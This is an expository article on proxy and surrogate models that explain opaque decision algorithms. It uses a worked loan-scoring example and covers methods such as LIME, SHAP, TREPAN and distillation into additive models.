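# Proxy and surrogate models as explanations of opaque decision algorithms

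## Opaque decision algorithms and the proxies used to explain them

An opaque decision algorithm sorts people or cases, such as loan applications to be granted or refused, by steps that the people who rely on it or are affected by its results cannot follow. Banks use such algorithms to score borrowers, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reading the algorithm itself is often not enough to explain it, so people study something simpler in its place, such as a small model that imitates the algorithm or a set of numbers for how much each input matters to it. Any such substitute is a *proxy*, and the algorithm it stands in for is the *target algorithm*, written f.

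### From features to a score, and from a score to a decision

Most target algorithms today are trained models. A developer collects past cases, each with its *features* (recorded facts such as an applicant's income) and its known outcome. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs come close to those outcomes. The developer then tests the model on cases held back from training, and after that the parameters stay fixed. The trained model is a mathematical function that takes features and returns a number. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding this function, or knowing what output each input produces, from understanding the machinery that computes it. Most proxies are meant to help people understand the function.

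The algorithm outputs a number called the *score*. In a loan model, it might be the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. Comparing the score with a threshold turns it into a *decision*, a yes or a no, but discards information. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

A small example makes the difference visible. A lender records two facts about each applicant: a = 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and b = 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 if not. The lender computes

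f = 0.2 + 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.2ab

and approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The four possible types of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant | a | b | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Steady income only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Approve |
| Low debt only | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |

Low debt raises the score by 0.1 for an applicant without a steady income and by 0.3 for an applicant with one. The difference comes from the last term of f, 0.2ab, which adds to the score only when both features are present. Statisticians call this an interaction. Räz lists the absence of interactions as one reason people can read a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features, because once they know what each feature contributes, they only have to add. The interaction in f prevents people from reading it this way, even though f is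 small.

Steady income alone determines every decision, so low debt never turns a refusal into an approval. Debt therefore affects the lender's score but not its decisions, and an explanation that doesn't specify which of the two it describes is likely to mislead.

Written out like this, f needs no explanation. Suppose instead that the formula is hidden, and an outsider can only enter the two features and read the resulting score and decision. Four queries would cover every possible input. With thirty yes-or-no features, the outsider would need more than a billion queries, and with features that vary continuously, such as income in dollars, no list of queries could cover every input. People who study real decision algorithms from outside are in roughly this position.

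### Why the workings are hidden

Opacity has three sources, which call for different remedies. The simplest is secrecy, which disclosure would remedy. The company that owns COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, treats the tool's workings as a trade secret, and the large platforms do the same with their ranking algorithms.

Disclosure does little for people who lack the expertise to understand what the owner discloses. A statistician may quickly understand a page of regression coefficients, while the applicant whose loan depends on them learns nothing from it. Proxies have the same problem, since one audience may understand a proxy that another cannot. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin observed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that specialists may cope with a small network of conditional probabilities, but lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted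 features.

Some models are too complex for even their developers to explain. The engineers who build a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, know how each unit works, how the units connect and how the network was trained. They still may be unable to say why a given input leads to a given output. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. The largest networks since then have had hundreds of billions of connections. The paper notes that a printout of every parameter and operation would be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it. It calls a description more complete if it lets people anticipate more situations, and interpretable if it is simple enough for its users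 to understand. Making a description more complete tends to make it less interpretable, so a proxy gives up some completeness to be interpretable.

One algorithm can be opaque for all of these reasons at once, such as a secret neural network that its own engineers could not explain even to an expert. A proxy built only from inputs and outputs is useful whatever the source of the opacity, because it needs no access to the code. But someone must supply the algorithm's outputs, so an outsider cannot build a proxy if the owner keeps those secret too.

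### Kinds of proxy, and the words for them

A *surrogate model* is a proxy that takes the same inputs as the target algorithm and returns its own outputs, so it could make decisions itself. In the lender example, the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady income" is a surrogate model. It gives the same decision as f for all four types of applicant, although it ignores debt and produces no scores.

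A *feature-importance measure* gives each feature a number for its influence on the target algorithm but does not return decisions. One simple measure is the average change in the score when a feature switches from 0 to 1. For steady income the change is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on debt, so the average is 0.5. For low debt it is 0.1 or 0.3, depending on income, so the average is 0.2. The averages show that income counts for more than debt. They also show that debt counts at all, which the surrogate rule does not show. But they are not enough to decide a loan application, because they include neither a starting score nor a threshold.

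An *attribution* is a set of importance numbers computed for one particular output. For example, the applicant with both advantages scores 0.9, but would score 0.3 without the steady income and 0.6 without the low debt. An attribution based on removal therefore assigns 0.6 to income and 0.3 to debt. Other methods give different numbers. Removing a feature is a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to an input made to see how the output responds. Many explanation methods consist largely of perturbations and some arithmetic on the results.

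The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Gilpin and colleagues reserve "proxy model" for an imitation that people can run and compare with the original. They contrast it with a salience map, which highlights the parts of an input or a computation that mattered most. In the wider sense of "proxy", a salience map also qualifies, since people study it to draw conclusions about the target algorithm. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because some methods fit a surrogate model and then show the user only its weights, as if they were importance numbers. In debates about discrimination, "proxy" refers to a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can for race, but this section does not use the word in that sense.

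Proxies also differ in reach. A *global* proxy describes the target algorithm's behaviour over all inputs, as the steady-income rule does, while a *local* proxy describes it only near one input. The formula 0.2 + 0.1b gives the exact score for every applicant without a steady income, but for the applicant with both advantages it gives 0.3 where f gives 0.9. Global proxies risk what *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes as smoothing away distinct regimes, meaning regions of the input space where the target behaves differently. The global importance of 0.2 for low debt has this flaw, because the true effect is 0.1 for some applicants and 0.3 for the rest.

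All of these are *post hoc* explanations, which an analyst makes after the developer has built the target algorithm and without changing it. The lender goes on using f. If the lender instead replaced f with the steady-income rule, the same rule would be an *inherently interpretable model*, one that makes the decisions itself and is simple enough for people to understand directly. Whether a simple model is a proxy depends on how it is used, so a reader who finds a decision tree in a company's documentation needs to know whether the tree decides cases or only describes another algorithm that does.

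The last distinction, between fidelity and accuracy, is the one people most often confuse. *Fidelity* is how closely a proxy agrees with the target algorithm, and *accuracy* is how closely it agrees with the facts. Suppose that f makes the right decision for 80 applicants in every 100. The steady-income rule copies all 100 decisions, including the 20 mistakes, as it should, so its fidelity is 100 percent and its accuracy is 80 percent. A surrogate may faithfully reproduce the target's errors, as Burger writes, so the two properties need to be assessed separately.

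A surrogate model can also be right where its target is wrong. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik trained neural networks to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, and derived decision trees from those networks. On test cases the networks were correct 90.6 percent of the time and the trees 87.6 percent, but tree and network agreed only 85.7 percent of the time. Since each case has only two possible answers, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in between 5 and 6 percent of cases. Those cases improve the tree's accuracy as a promoter detector, but they are errors if the tree is meant to show what the network does.

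The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that must match the target only on a finite set of cases from surrogates that must give the same output on every input in the domain of interest. It finds that most surrogates in common use have to meet only the looser requirement. The steady-income rule meets the stricter one for decisions, but it only has to match the target on four inputs.

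### Where the methods came from

The practice predates the present interest in machine learning and began with engineers and management scientists whose computer simulations were too slow or too complicated to explore directly. According to Barton's introductory *Tutorial* (2020), Robert Blanning originated the idea of a metamodel, a model of a model, in 1974 and 1975. Kleijnen (1975), in *A Comment on Blanning's “Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis”*, distinguished the "decision model", such as a program that simulates a queue, from its metamodel, which was meant to measure how sensitive the output (mean waiting time, say) is to inputs such as the number of service stations. He proposed using linear regression as the metamodel. Engineers also came to run metamodels in place of slow simulations, and Barton describes both uses. His worked example shows the risk of applying a local proxy outside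 the range it was fitted to. A straight line fitted to simulated queues with mean service times between 0.7 and 0.95 correctly shows that waits grow as service slows, but extended to a service time of zero it gives an average wait of about minus 44 time units. In engineering, "surrogate" still usually means a fast stand-in for a simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish this from the simplified, readable proxy of explainable machine learning, and observe that the fast stand-in is often itself a black box.

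Researchers on neural networks came to proxies through a different method, rule extraction, which derives if-then rules from a trained network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on the subject and dated the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, when Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Some of these methods derived rules unit by unit from inside the network. Others, including Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, queried the network and used only its outputs. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had waned, and revived with deep learning. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced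 LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of any classifier near one input. A year later Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a score among the features. These two methods made proxy explanations common. Palar and colleagues found that publications on interpretable and explainable machine learning rose markedly from about 2018, reaching some 8,000 in 2025 for the most frequent pair of search terms, though the spread of deep learning would have raised the count anyway. Burger still uses LIME and SHAP as examples in November 2026, in a passage on how the explanations they produce can change with the choice of perturbations.

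## Deciding whether the proxy must reproduce decisions or only reveal structure

Anyone explaining an algorithm needs to decide what the proxy is for before choosing a method such as LIME or SHAP. A proxy can replace the target algorithm and make decisions in its place. It can reproduce the target's decisions to give people something simpler to study, while the target goes on deciding. Or it can reveal part of the target's structure, such as which features matter most, without returning any decisions. A proxy that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another, because each requires it to match something different.

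### Replacing, reproducing and revealing

A proxy that replaces the target has to make good decisions. If the lender retires f and approves everyone with a steady income, the test is whether those people repay. Agreement with f matters only so far as f was right or the lender wants continuity. Some very simple rules do well by this standard. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a checklist that Jung and colleagues published in 2017 for judges deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The checklist uses two features, the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) trained on 64 features. The method used to build it was also competitive with opaque algorithms in 22 other domains.

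Páez counts the checklist among the surrogate models that help people understand opaque ones, but the comparison doesn't support this. Equal performance means that the checklist and the forest made about the same number of mistakes. They may have made different ones, as Craven and Shavlik's trees and networks did. The result is a reason to consider using the checklist, but weak evidence about how the forest treats any particular defendant. A replacement explains only its own decisions, so it can't explain why f refused someone last year.

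A proxy meant to reproduce decisions has to match the outputs of the target algorithm f. Páez describes the aim as finding a simpler model M such that M(x) ≈ f(x). The builder must still choose how close the match must be and over which inputs x. If the match holds for applicants similar to a new one, people can use M to infer what f will decide about that applicant, but the match does not justify inferring that f reaches its decision in the same way.

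Suppose the lender's form also asks whether the applicant lives north of the river. The function f doesn't use the answer, but in the lender's files everyone with a steady income lives north of the river and nobody else does. The rule "approve anyone who lives north of the river" then reproduces every decision on file, just as the steady-income rule does. But anyone who took the address rule to describe how f works would wrongly conclude that the lender decides by address. The two rules give different decisions only when an applicant breaks the pattern, for example by having a steady income and living south of the river.

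Real surrogates have the same problem in milder forms. Many models with different features and weights may perform a task about equally well, which machine learning researchers call the Rashomon effect. Páez concludes that nobody can judge a surrogate by its structure alone. Matching outputs is not enough for an explanation either, since engineers can compress a deep network into a shallower one that gives similar outputs but is still a black box. Critics worry that a surrogate that works quite differently from its target can only rationalise the target's decisions. *Understanding idealization and explainable AI* replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their targets and still help people understand them.

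A proxy that reveals structure has to match one property of the target, and the analyst must define that property before checking the match. The lender's importance numbers, 0.5 for income and 0.2 for debt, match the features' average effects on f's score. A reader can infer from them that income moves the score more than debt does on average, but can't infer any applicant's decision, because two algorithms with the same importance numbers can make different decisions.

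*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) adds two warnings about importance. First, importance is a statistic about a population, so it is a poor guide to the individual someone is about to act on. This applies to global importance, and less to an attribution. Second, importance is an artifact of the trained algorithm, not a property of the real-world system it models, because a different algorithm would produce a different ranking. This is a serious defect for an economist who wants to know why people repay loans, but not for someone explaining f, who wants to know about this particular algorithm, as long as they don't conclude that a steady income makes people repay.

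### Learning about one thing by studying another

Philosophers of science describe what people do with proxies as *surrogative reasoning*, a term Chris Swoyer introduced in 1991 for using one object to learn about another. Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* gives the standard illustration. A map of the London Underground is a sheet of glossy paper with coloured lines, and the network is a system of tunnels, trains and platforms, but a passenger can use the map to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. The Underground's logo also stands for the network, but a passenger can't use it to plan a journey.

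According to Contessa, the difference is that the passenger interprets the map in terms of the network, taking each coloured line for a train service and each name for a station. Proxies need interpretation too. A reader can learn little more from the numbers 0.5 and 0.2 than from a logo until someone explains that they are average changes in a score.

Contessa also separates valid inferences from sound ones. An inference is valid if it follows from the usual interpretation of the map, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the network. A map from the 1930s shows no direct line between Euston and Oxford Circus, so the inference that no direct train runs between them is valid, but it is unsound today because the Victoria line now connects them. The old map still represents the network, although it misrepresents part of it, and a passenger who knows its age can keep using it without treating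 a missing line as evidence of a missing service. The steady-income rule calls for the same care. It omits debt, but someone who knows that the rule matches only f's decisions won't conclude that debt has no effect on the score.

A map can be faithful without being a replica. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) recalls satires by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the country and people abandon it. The entry also sets out Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's account of representation, called DEKI after its four parts. The model *denotes* its target. It *exemplifies* certain properties, which means it has them and draws attention to them, as a paint maker's sample card exemplifies a colour but not the card's rectangular shape. A *key* translates those properties into properties of the target, which the model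 then *imputes* to the target, rightly or wrongly. One of their examples is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, which models an economy with pipes and tanks. Its key converts a litre of water into a sum of money.

Explanations of algorithms most often go wrong because they lack a key that tells people how to interpret them. In a bar chart of importance numbers, people can see at once that one bar is longer than another, but they can't tell what that implies about f unless they know how the measure is defined and which population of applicants it was calculated from.

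### Object, property and inference

Anyone presenting a proxy for a decision algorithm should be able to state three things: the object that people study, the property of the target that this object preserves, and the inference that this property permits. The table applies them to four proxies for the lender's algorithm. For the salience map (many authors write "saliency map"), we assume that the lender works from a picture of the application form and that the applicant has both advantages.

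| Proxy | Object studied | Property of f preserved | Inference permitted | Inference not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | "Approve if steady income" | The decision for each type of applicant | What f decides about an applicant | That debt has no effect on the score |
| Linear fit | 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b | Every score, to within 0.05 | Roughly what score an applicant gets | That low debt is worth the same to everyone |
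| Importance ranking | Income first, debt second | The order of the average effects on the score | That income moves the score more, on average | How much more, or what f decides |
| Salience map | One form, with the income box shaded dark and the debt box light | The fall in that applicant's score when each entry is removed | Which entries this score depended on most | What matters for other applicants |

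The linear fit is the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error relative to f's scores. It gives 0.15, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.85 where f gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. None of its errors moves a score across the threshold of 0.5, so it gets every decision right. Its weights, 0.5 and 0.2, match the importance measure. The fit differs from the importance numbers only because it includes a starting value, 0.15, and an instruction to add, which let anyone calculate a score from an applicant's features and compare it with the threshold.

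Replacing f and reproducing its decisions both require a function from inputs to outputs. A replacement must return a decision for every applicant, and a reproduction must return outputs that can be compared with f's. Revealing structure does not require such a function, because an analyst can measure the importance of f's inputs by changing them and recording the results, without building a second model.

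Many analysts build a surrogate anyway and take importance scores from it, so the scores are two steps removed from the target. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which studies how much each of a data analyst's choices affects the accuracy of the final result, gives an example of how this fails. In a simulation with three choices, two mattered only in combination, the third mattered on its own, and the pair had the larger influence. Importance scores from a regression, a random forest and another fitted model all ranked the independent choice first. The regression gave the pair no importance. A model that only adds up separate effects will miss a feature that raises the output in one setting of its partner and lowers it equally in the other, because the feature's average effect is zero. The paper's own measure, DECIDE, ranked the choices correctly. However, the example was built to produce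 the failure, so it shows that such errors happen but doesn't establish how common they are.

Salience maps need particular care at the second step because their name describes a format and doesn't specify which property they preserve. Some methods cover parts of an image and record how the output changes. Others use quantities inside the network, and according to Gilpin and colleagues, these methods differ in how much they emphasize where the network is most active and where a change would most affect the output. Two maps of the same image may therefore differ without either being wrong. Even a correct map is coarse. Páez reports the objection that, in a heat map for a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest x-rays, the hottest region contains both useful and useless information for a clinician, and the map doesn't show what in that region influenced the diagnosis.

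### Narrow and broad uses of the word "proxy"

Researchers disagree about whether an importance ranking or a salience map is a proxy at all. Gilpin and colleagues reserve the word for models that imitate the original, because analysts can compare imitations by measuring how well they agree with the original and how complex they are, for instance by counting the nonzero weights in a LIME model. A salience map makes no predictions, so analysts need a substitute task to evaluate it, such as comparing it with a brute-force record of how the output changes when they cover each part of the image. *Annexe 3* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly describes a surrogate model as an understandable proxy of a complex one, and cautions that such approximations often fail to capture the full extent of interactions among features.

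*Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (Lin, Shafiee and colleagues, 2019) draws a different distinction, between "proxy" strategies, which approximate a network from its inputs and outputs, and "direct" strategies, which inspect its internal behaviour, for example through gradients (rates at which the output changes as the input changes). It classes LIME and SHAP as proxies, although both usually present their results as importance numbers. A direct method is attractive because it has no second model that could be wrong. Lin and colleagues removed the regions that each method marked as critical in 410 photographs, and counted how often an image classifier changed its answer or lost at least half its confidence. This happened about 38 percent of the time for LIME and 44 percent for SHAP, compared with 51 percent for Expected Gradients and 76 percent for GSInquire, which are both direct methods.

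Four methods are too few to show that directness made the difference. Lin and colleagues also note that SHAP and Expected Gradients both approximate Shapley values, so the boundary they draw separates two estimates of the same property. Páez divides the methods by scope and excludes LIME and SHAP from surrogate models because they explain single predictions. Gilpin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, by contrast, count LIME as a proxy.

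The case for a broader use starts from what the methods have in common. Gilpin and colleagues sort explanations into three groups by what they explain. The first concerns a network's *processing*, or why a given input leads to a given output. The second concerns its *representation*, or what information its layers and units contain. The third consists of systems designed to explain themselves. Proxy models, decision trees, rule extraction and salience maps all come under processing, so even in this taxonomy an imitation and a salience map address the same question. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, likewise group salience maps with simple imitating models, as post hoc techniques that study inputs and outputs but leave open how the model works.

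Anyone who relies on either kind has to ask whether what is true of the simpler object is also true of the target. If "proxy" refers only to models that reproduce decisions, people can easily forget to ask this about importance numbers, which can look like direct readings from the algorithm. If the term covers both kinds, people may expect a fidelity percentage from something that returns no outputs. Calling both kinds proxies, and stating each time whether the proxy is meant to reproduce decisions or only reveal structure, avoids most of the confusion.

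*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be an approximation of the old one or isomorphic to it, a distinction that does not match the division in this dispute. An approximation is a function g whose outputs are close to f's, for example as measured by squared difference. The linear fit is an approximation because it is off by only 0.05 for each type of applicant, an average squared difference of 0.0025. Two things are isomorphic when they have exactly the same structure in different forms. A table of the lender's four possible scores is isomorphic to the formula for f, and many people would find it easier to read.

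An exact match does not guarantee understanding. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone may understand a sentence in English but not its equivalent in another language. They also describe how an approximate interpretation can gradually become an exact one. A builder can keep querying a neural network and fit a decision tree more and more closely to its outputs, but the trees that result from useful networks tend to be very large. A tree that large no longer simplifies the network, so any help it still gives comes from the familiar form of a tree.

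Importance measures fit awkwardly into this scheme. Erasmus and colleagues treat the search for the features behind a single prediction as a local approximation, which favours the broad use of "proxy". But a ranking of features has no outputs to subtract from f's, so squared difference cannot measure how well it approximates f. Beisbart and Räz object instead to the underlying definition of interpretation. They find it "rather stipulative", because computer scientists usually want to understand an algorithm rather than clarify an explanation they already have. They seem right about how the word is used, but the distinction between a close match and an exact one still holds.

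### Matching the proxy to the question

Suppose again that the lender's formula is hidden, and that four people have questions about it.

A broker who wants to predict which new clients the lender will approve needs a surrogate model that reproduces decisions for the kind of people the broker sends. The steady-income rule is enough for this at the current threshold. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7, f refuses applicants who have only a steady income, but the rule still approves them. The linear fit still matches f's decisions at 0.7, since it gives those applicants 0.65 and gives applicants with both advantages 0.85. At a threshold of 0.62, however, it wrongly approves the first group, whose true score is 0.6. A broker who expects the threshold to change should therefore use a surrogate that reproduces scores, and should check how large its errors are near any threshold the lender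 might choose.

A regulator wants to know whether the lender's algorithm uses applicants' addresses. Surrogate models are a poor guide here, because one that includes the address and one that doesn't can match the algorithm's decisions on the files equally well. The regulator needs a measure that reveals structure, and must first decide what "uses" means. Changing only the address on a form never changes the score, so the address has no direct influence. But the algorithm has approved everyone north of the river and refused everyone south of it, so an applicant's address still predicts the decision.

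*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) proposes a measure for this situation. The auditor alters the data as little as possible until the other features no longer predict the one in question, then measures how much accuracy the target model loses. In the lender's files income predicts address, so the auditor would have to alter the income entries, and f would make more mistakes. By this measure the address has influence, all of it indirect. This is the measure a regulator wants when worried about which neighbourhoods get loans, while an engineer checking the code wants the direct one.

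Suppose an applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt wants to contest a refusal. The global ranking puts income above debt, but it doesn't show whether correcting either entry would be enough to change the decision. The applicant needs a local proxy that reproduces decisions for similar cases, even if it is wrong about everyone else. Here two queries to f would be enough. Low debt would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.3, which is still a refusal, while a steady income would raise it to 0.6, which is an approval. An error in the recorded income is therefore worth contesting, but correcting an error about debt alone would not change the decision.

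Advice about how to succeed next time is harder to give. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that such explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model will stay the same. Few people can get a steady income just by deciding to, and the lender may have changed f by the time they do.

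The lender's managers, finally, want to replace f with a simpler rule, so they should compare each possible replacement with actual repayments. Suppose, as before, that f is right about 80 applicants in every 100. It approves all 25 who have only a steady income, of whom 10 repay and 15 default. The managers can know this because they lent those people money. A rule that approves only applicants with both advantages would refuse all 25, and would be right about 15 of them instead of 10. It agrees with f about everyone else, so its accuracy is 85 percent and its fidelity 75 percent. It is therefore better for lending than the steady-income rule, although it describes f less faithfully.

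## Building a surrogate model that reproduces the decisions

The broker needs a surrogate model that works for every client, while the refused applicant needs one that works for cases like their own. People build both in much the same way. The methods differ mostly in which inputs the builder tries and how much weight each input gets.

### The general procedure

The builder first picks a class of models simple enough to read, such as trees with at most ten questions or weighted sums of at most six features. The builder then chooses inputs, which can be past cases, invented cases, or altered copies of a single case, and records the target algorithm's answer to each. A standard training procedure fits the surrogate to these answers, giving more weight to any inputs where agreement matters more. People can then read the surrogate by following a path through the tree or comparing the weights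 in the sum.

A surrogate is trained like an ordinary model, except that it learns the answers of the target f instead of the real outcomes. This makes training data easy to get, because anyone who can query f can make up an applicant and see what score f gives, whereas no one can observe whether a made-up applicant would repay.

The fitting step balances agreement against simplicity. Among the models g in the chosen class, it looks for the one with the smallest value of

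Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + λ × Ω(g)

Here z runs over the chosen inputs and w(z) is the weight of each. Ω(g) measures complexity, for example as the number of splits in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each unit of complexity. To match decisions instead of scores, the builder counts disagreements instead of squared differences. *Context-Adaptive Inference* states the goal in almost the same form and defines faithfulness relative to a specified set of inputs on which people will use the surrogate.

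The builder's choice of λ can determine which features appear in the explanation. Suppose the builder fits trees to the lender's scores, gives each of the four types of applicant a weight of one quarter, and penalizes each split by λ.

| Tree | Splits | Average squared error | Total if λ = 0.02 | Total if λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone (0.5) | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
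| Split on income | 1 | 0.0125 | **0.0325** | 0.0175 |
| Split on income, then on debt for those with a steady income | 2 | 0.00125 | 0.04125 | **0.01125** |
| Separate score for each type | 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

With the higher complexity penalty, the best tree uses only income, so its reader learns nothing about the role of debt. Lowering the penalty adds debt to the best tree, even though the algorithm f hasn't changed.

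Whether the surrogate is fitted to scores or to decisions matters as much. The one-split tree "approve if income is steady" already matches every decision, so a second split cannot improve the match, and any penalty for extra splits rules it out. The tree therefore omits debt, even though debt affects the score.

A weighted sum behaves similarly. The linear fit to the scores, 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b, is off by 0.05 each time, so its squared errors add up to 0.01, while the squared differences between the scores and their mean of 0.5 add up to 0.30. The fit therefore accounts for 1 − 0.01/0.30, or 96.7 percent, of the variation in the scores, a proportion called R². Fitting the sum to the decisions instead, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, gives a alone, with zero weight on debt. A builder who can obtain scores will usually learn more about f from them than from the decisions.

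### TREPAN and the use of extra queries

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1996 algorithm for turning a trained neural network into a decision tree, set the pattern for global surrogates. It relabels each of the network's training cases with the network's prediction, then starts the tree as a single leaf containing all the cases.

TREPAN then adds one question at a time. Most tree-growing algorithms of the period finished one branch before starting the next, but TREPAN always expands the leaf where a new question could improve fidelity most. It estimates this potential as

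reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf that receives 10 percent of inputs and agrees with the network on half of them scores 0.05. It takes priority over a leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and agrees on nine tenths, which scores 0.04.

An ordinary algorithm chooses the question by comparing candidates on the training cases that reach the leaf, and fewer cases reach each leaf as the tree grows. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets described 303 heart patients. If a tree had eight nodes at its fourth level, each would receive fewer than 40 patients on average, and a question that separates 40 patients well may do so by chance. TREPAN avoids this problem by inventing more cases and querying the network about them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases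 before choosing any question. Each invented case must fit the answers already given on the path to that leaf. TREPAN draws values for the remaining features at random, matching their frequencies in the training data.

Extra queries also help when the data are ambiguous. Income and address coincide in the lender's files, so a tree grown from the files alone could split on either. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of its invented applicants would have a steady income and live south of the river. The algorithm f approves these applicants, so the tree would split on income rather than address.

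But drawing each feature separately also produces impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. The tree may then use some of its few questions to reproduce how the network treats these cases.

Once TREPAN has found the best single question, it tries to extend it into a compound one that requires at least m out of n conditions. For example, the question might be whether an applicant has at least two of steady income, low debt and no missed payments. The search adds one condition at a time, with or without raising m, and keeps the additions that better separate the network's answers. Compound questions make trees shorter, but each one takes longer to read.

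TREPAN stops growing a branch when nearly all inputs that reach it get the same answer. It keeps querying until there is about 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of those inputs do. The user can also cap the size of the tree, which Craven and Shavlik limited to 15 questions.

TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 94.1 percent of test cases for heart disease, 95.9 percent for votes in the US Congress and 92.4 percent for stretches of DNA that code for proteins, but only 85.7 percent for the promoter data. They also predicted the actual outcomes more accurately than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, grew directly from the recorded outcomes. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees were 81.8 percent accurate, compared with 71.0 percent for C4.5's trees and 84.5 percent for the network. On the protein data, TREPAN used 10 questions, containing 36 conditions in all, while C4.5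 used 155 questions.

Later methods kept the queries but improved the invented cases. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) modelled the training data as a mixture of clusters, which preserves some of the links between features, and sampled new cases for each branch from that model. In 12 comparisons with CART, another standard algorithm for growing trees, their trees had higher fidelity every time, by margins that ranged from slight to substantial. For a random forest that predicted prostate cancer, their tree's agreement with the forest was 0.900 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.818 for CART.

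They also ran their method ten times on one forest and compared the resulting trees. With 2,000 samples for each split, an average of 52 percent of the corresponding questions were identical. With 20,000 samples the figure was 67 percent, compared with 25 percent for an older method. This is a gain in stability, but about a third of the questions still differed between runs. The trees therefore cannot all mirror the same computation, however well each predicts the forest's answers, which undercuts the paper's statement that a good approximation "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model".

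A single decision tree can exactly reproduce a tree ensemble, such as a random forest. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile any random forest into the smallest tree that gives the same output on every input. That tree can still be too large to read, and finding it is hard. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

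### Distillation into additive models

Engineers developed a similar procedure, called distillation, to make models faster. A large "teacher" model labels a set of cases, and a small "student" model learns from the labels. The student need not be readable, since its purpose is to use less computation while losing little accuracy. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues used distillation to explain models by choosing students that people could inspect.

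Their students are additive models, which have the form

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at every value the feature can take, which is more information than a single importance number. It could show, for example, that extra income raises a loan score steeply up to some level and has no effect above it. When features can only be 0 or 1, each curve is just two points, so the additive student of the lender's algorithm is the linear fit 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b. This fit adds half of the coefficient of the interaction 0.2ab to each weight, raising 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.2, and leaves an error of 0.05.

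Tan and colleagues distilled neural networks trained on five data sets. On one of these, loan risk scores from an online lender, their two student models had typical errors of 1.71 and 1.74 points relative to the network, compared with 3.85 for partial dependence, an older technique that varies one feature at a time and averages the outputs. The methods differed little on credit data from the scoring company FICO, where the students' errors were 0.14 and 0.15 and the other methods' errors were 0.16.

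In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on pneumonia data after dividing blood oxygen and breathing rate into a few broad bands. The student models received only the original, continuous measurements as inputs, yet their curves showed steps at the edges of the bands. Because the researchers had deliberately built this structure into the networks, the result is better evidence that the curves reveal something about the target model than a low error alone would be. However, the experiment concerns the effects of single features, and a student without interaction terms cannot show how two features work together.

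This kind of distillation only requires the teacher to label a training set, so it takes few resources. But it lacks TREPAN's advantage with ambiguous data, because a student trained only on the lender's files cannot separate the effect of income from that of address.

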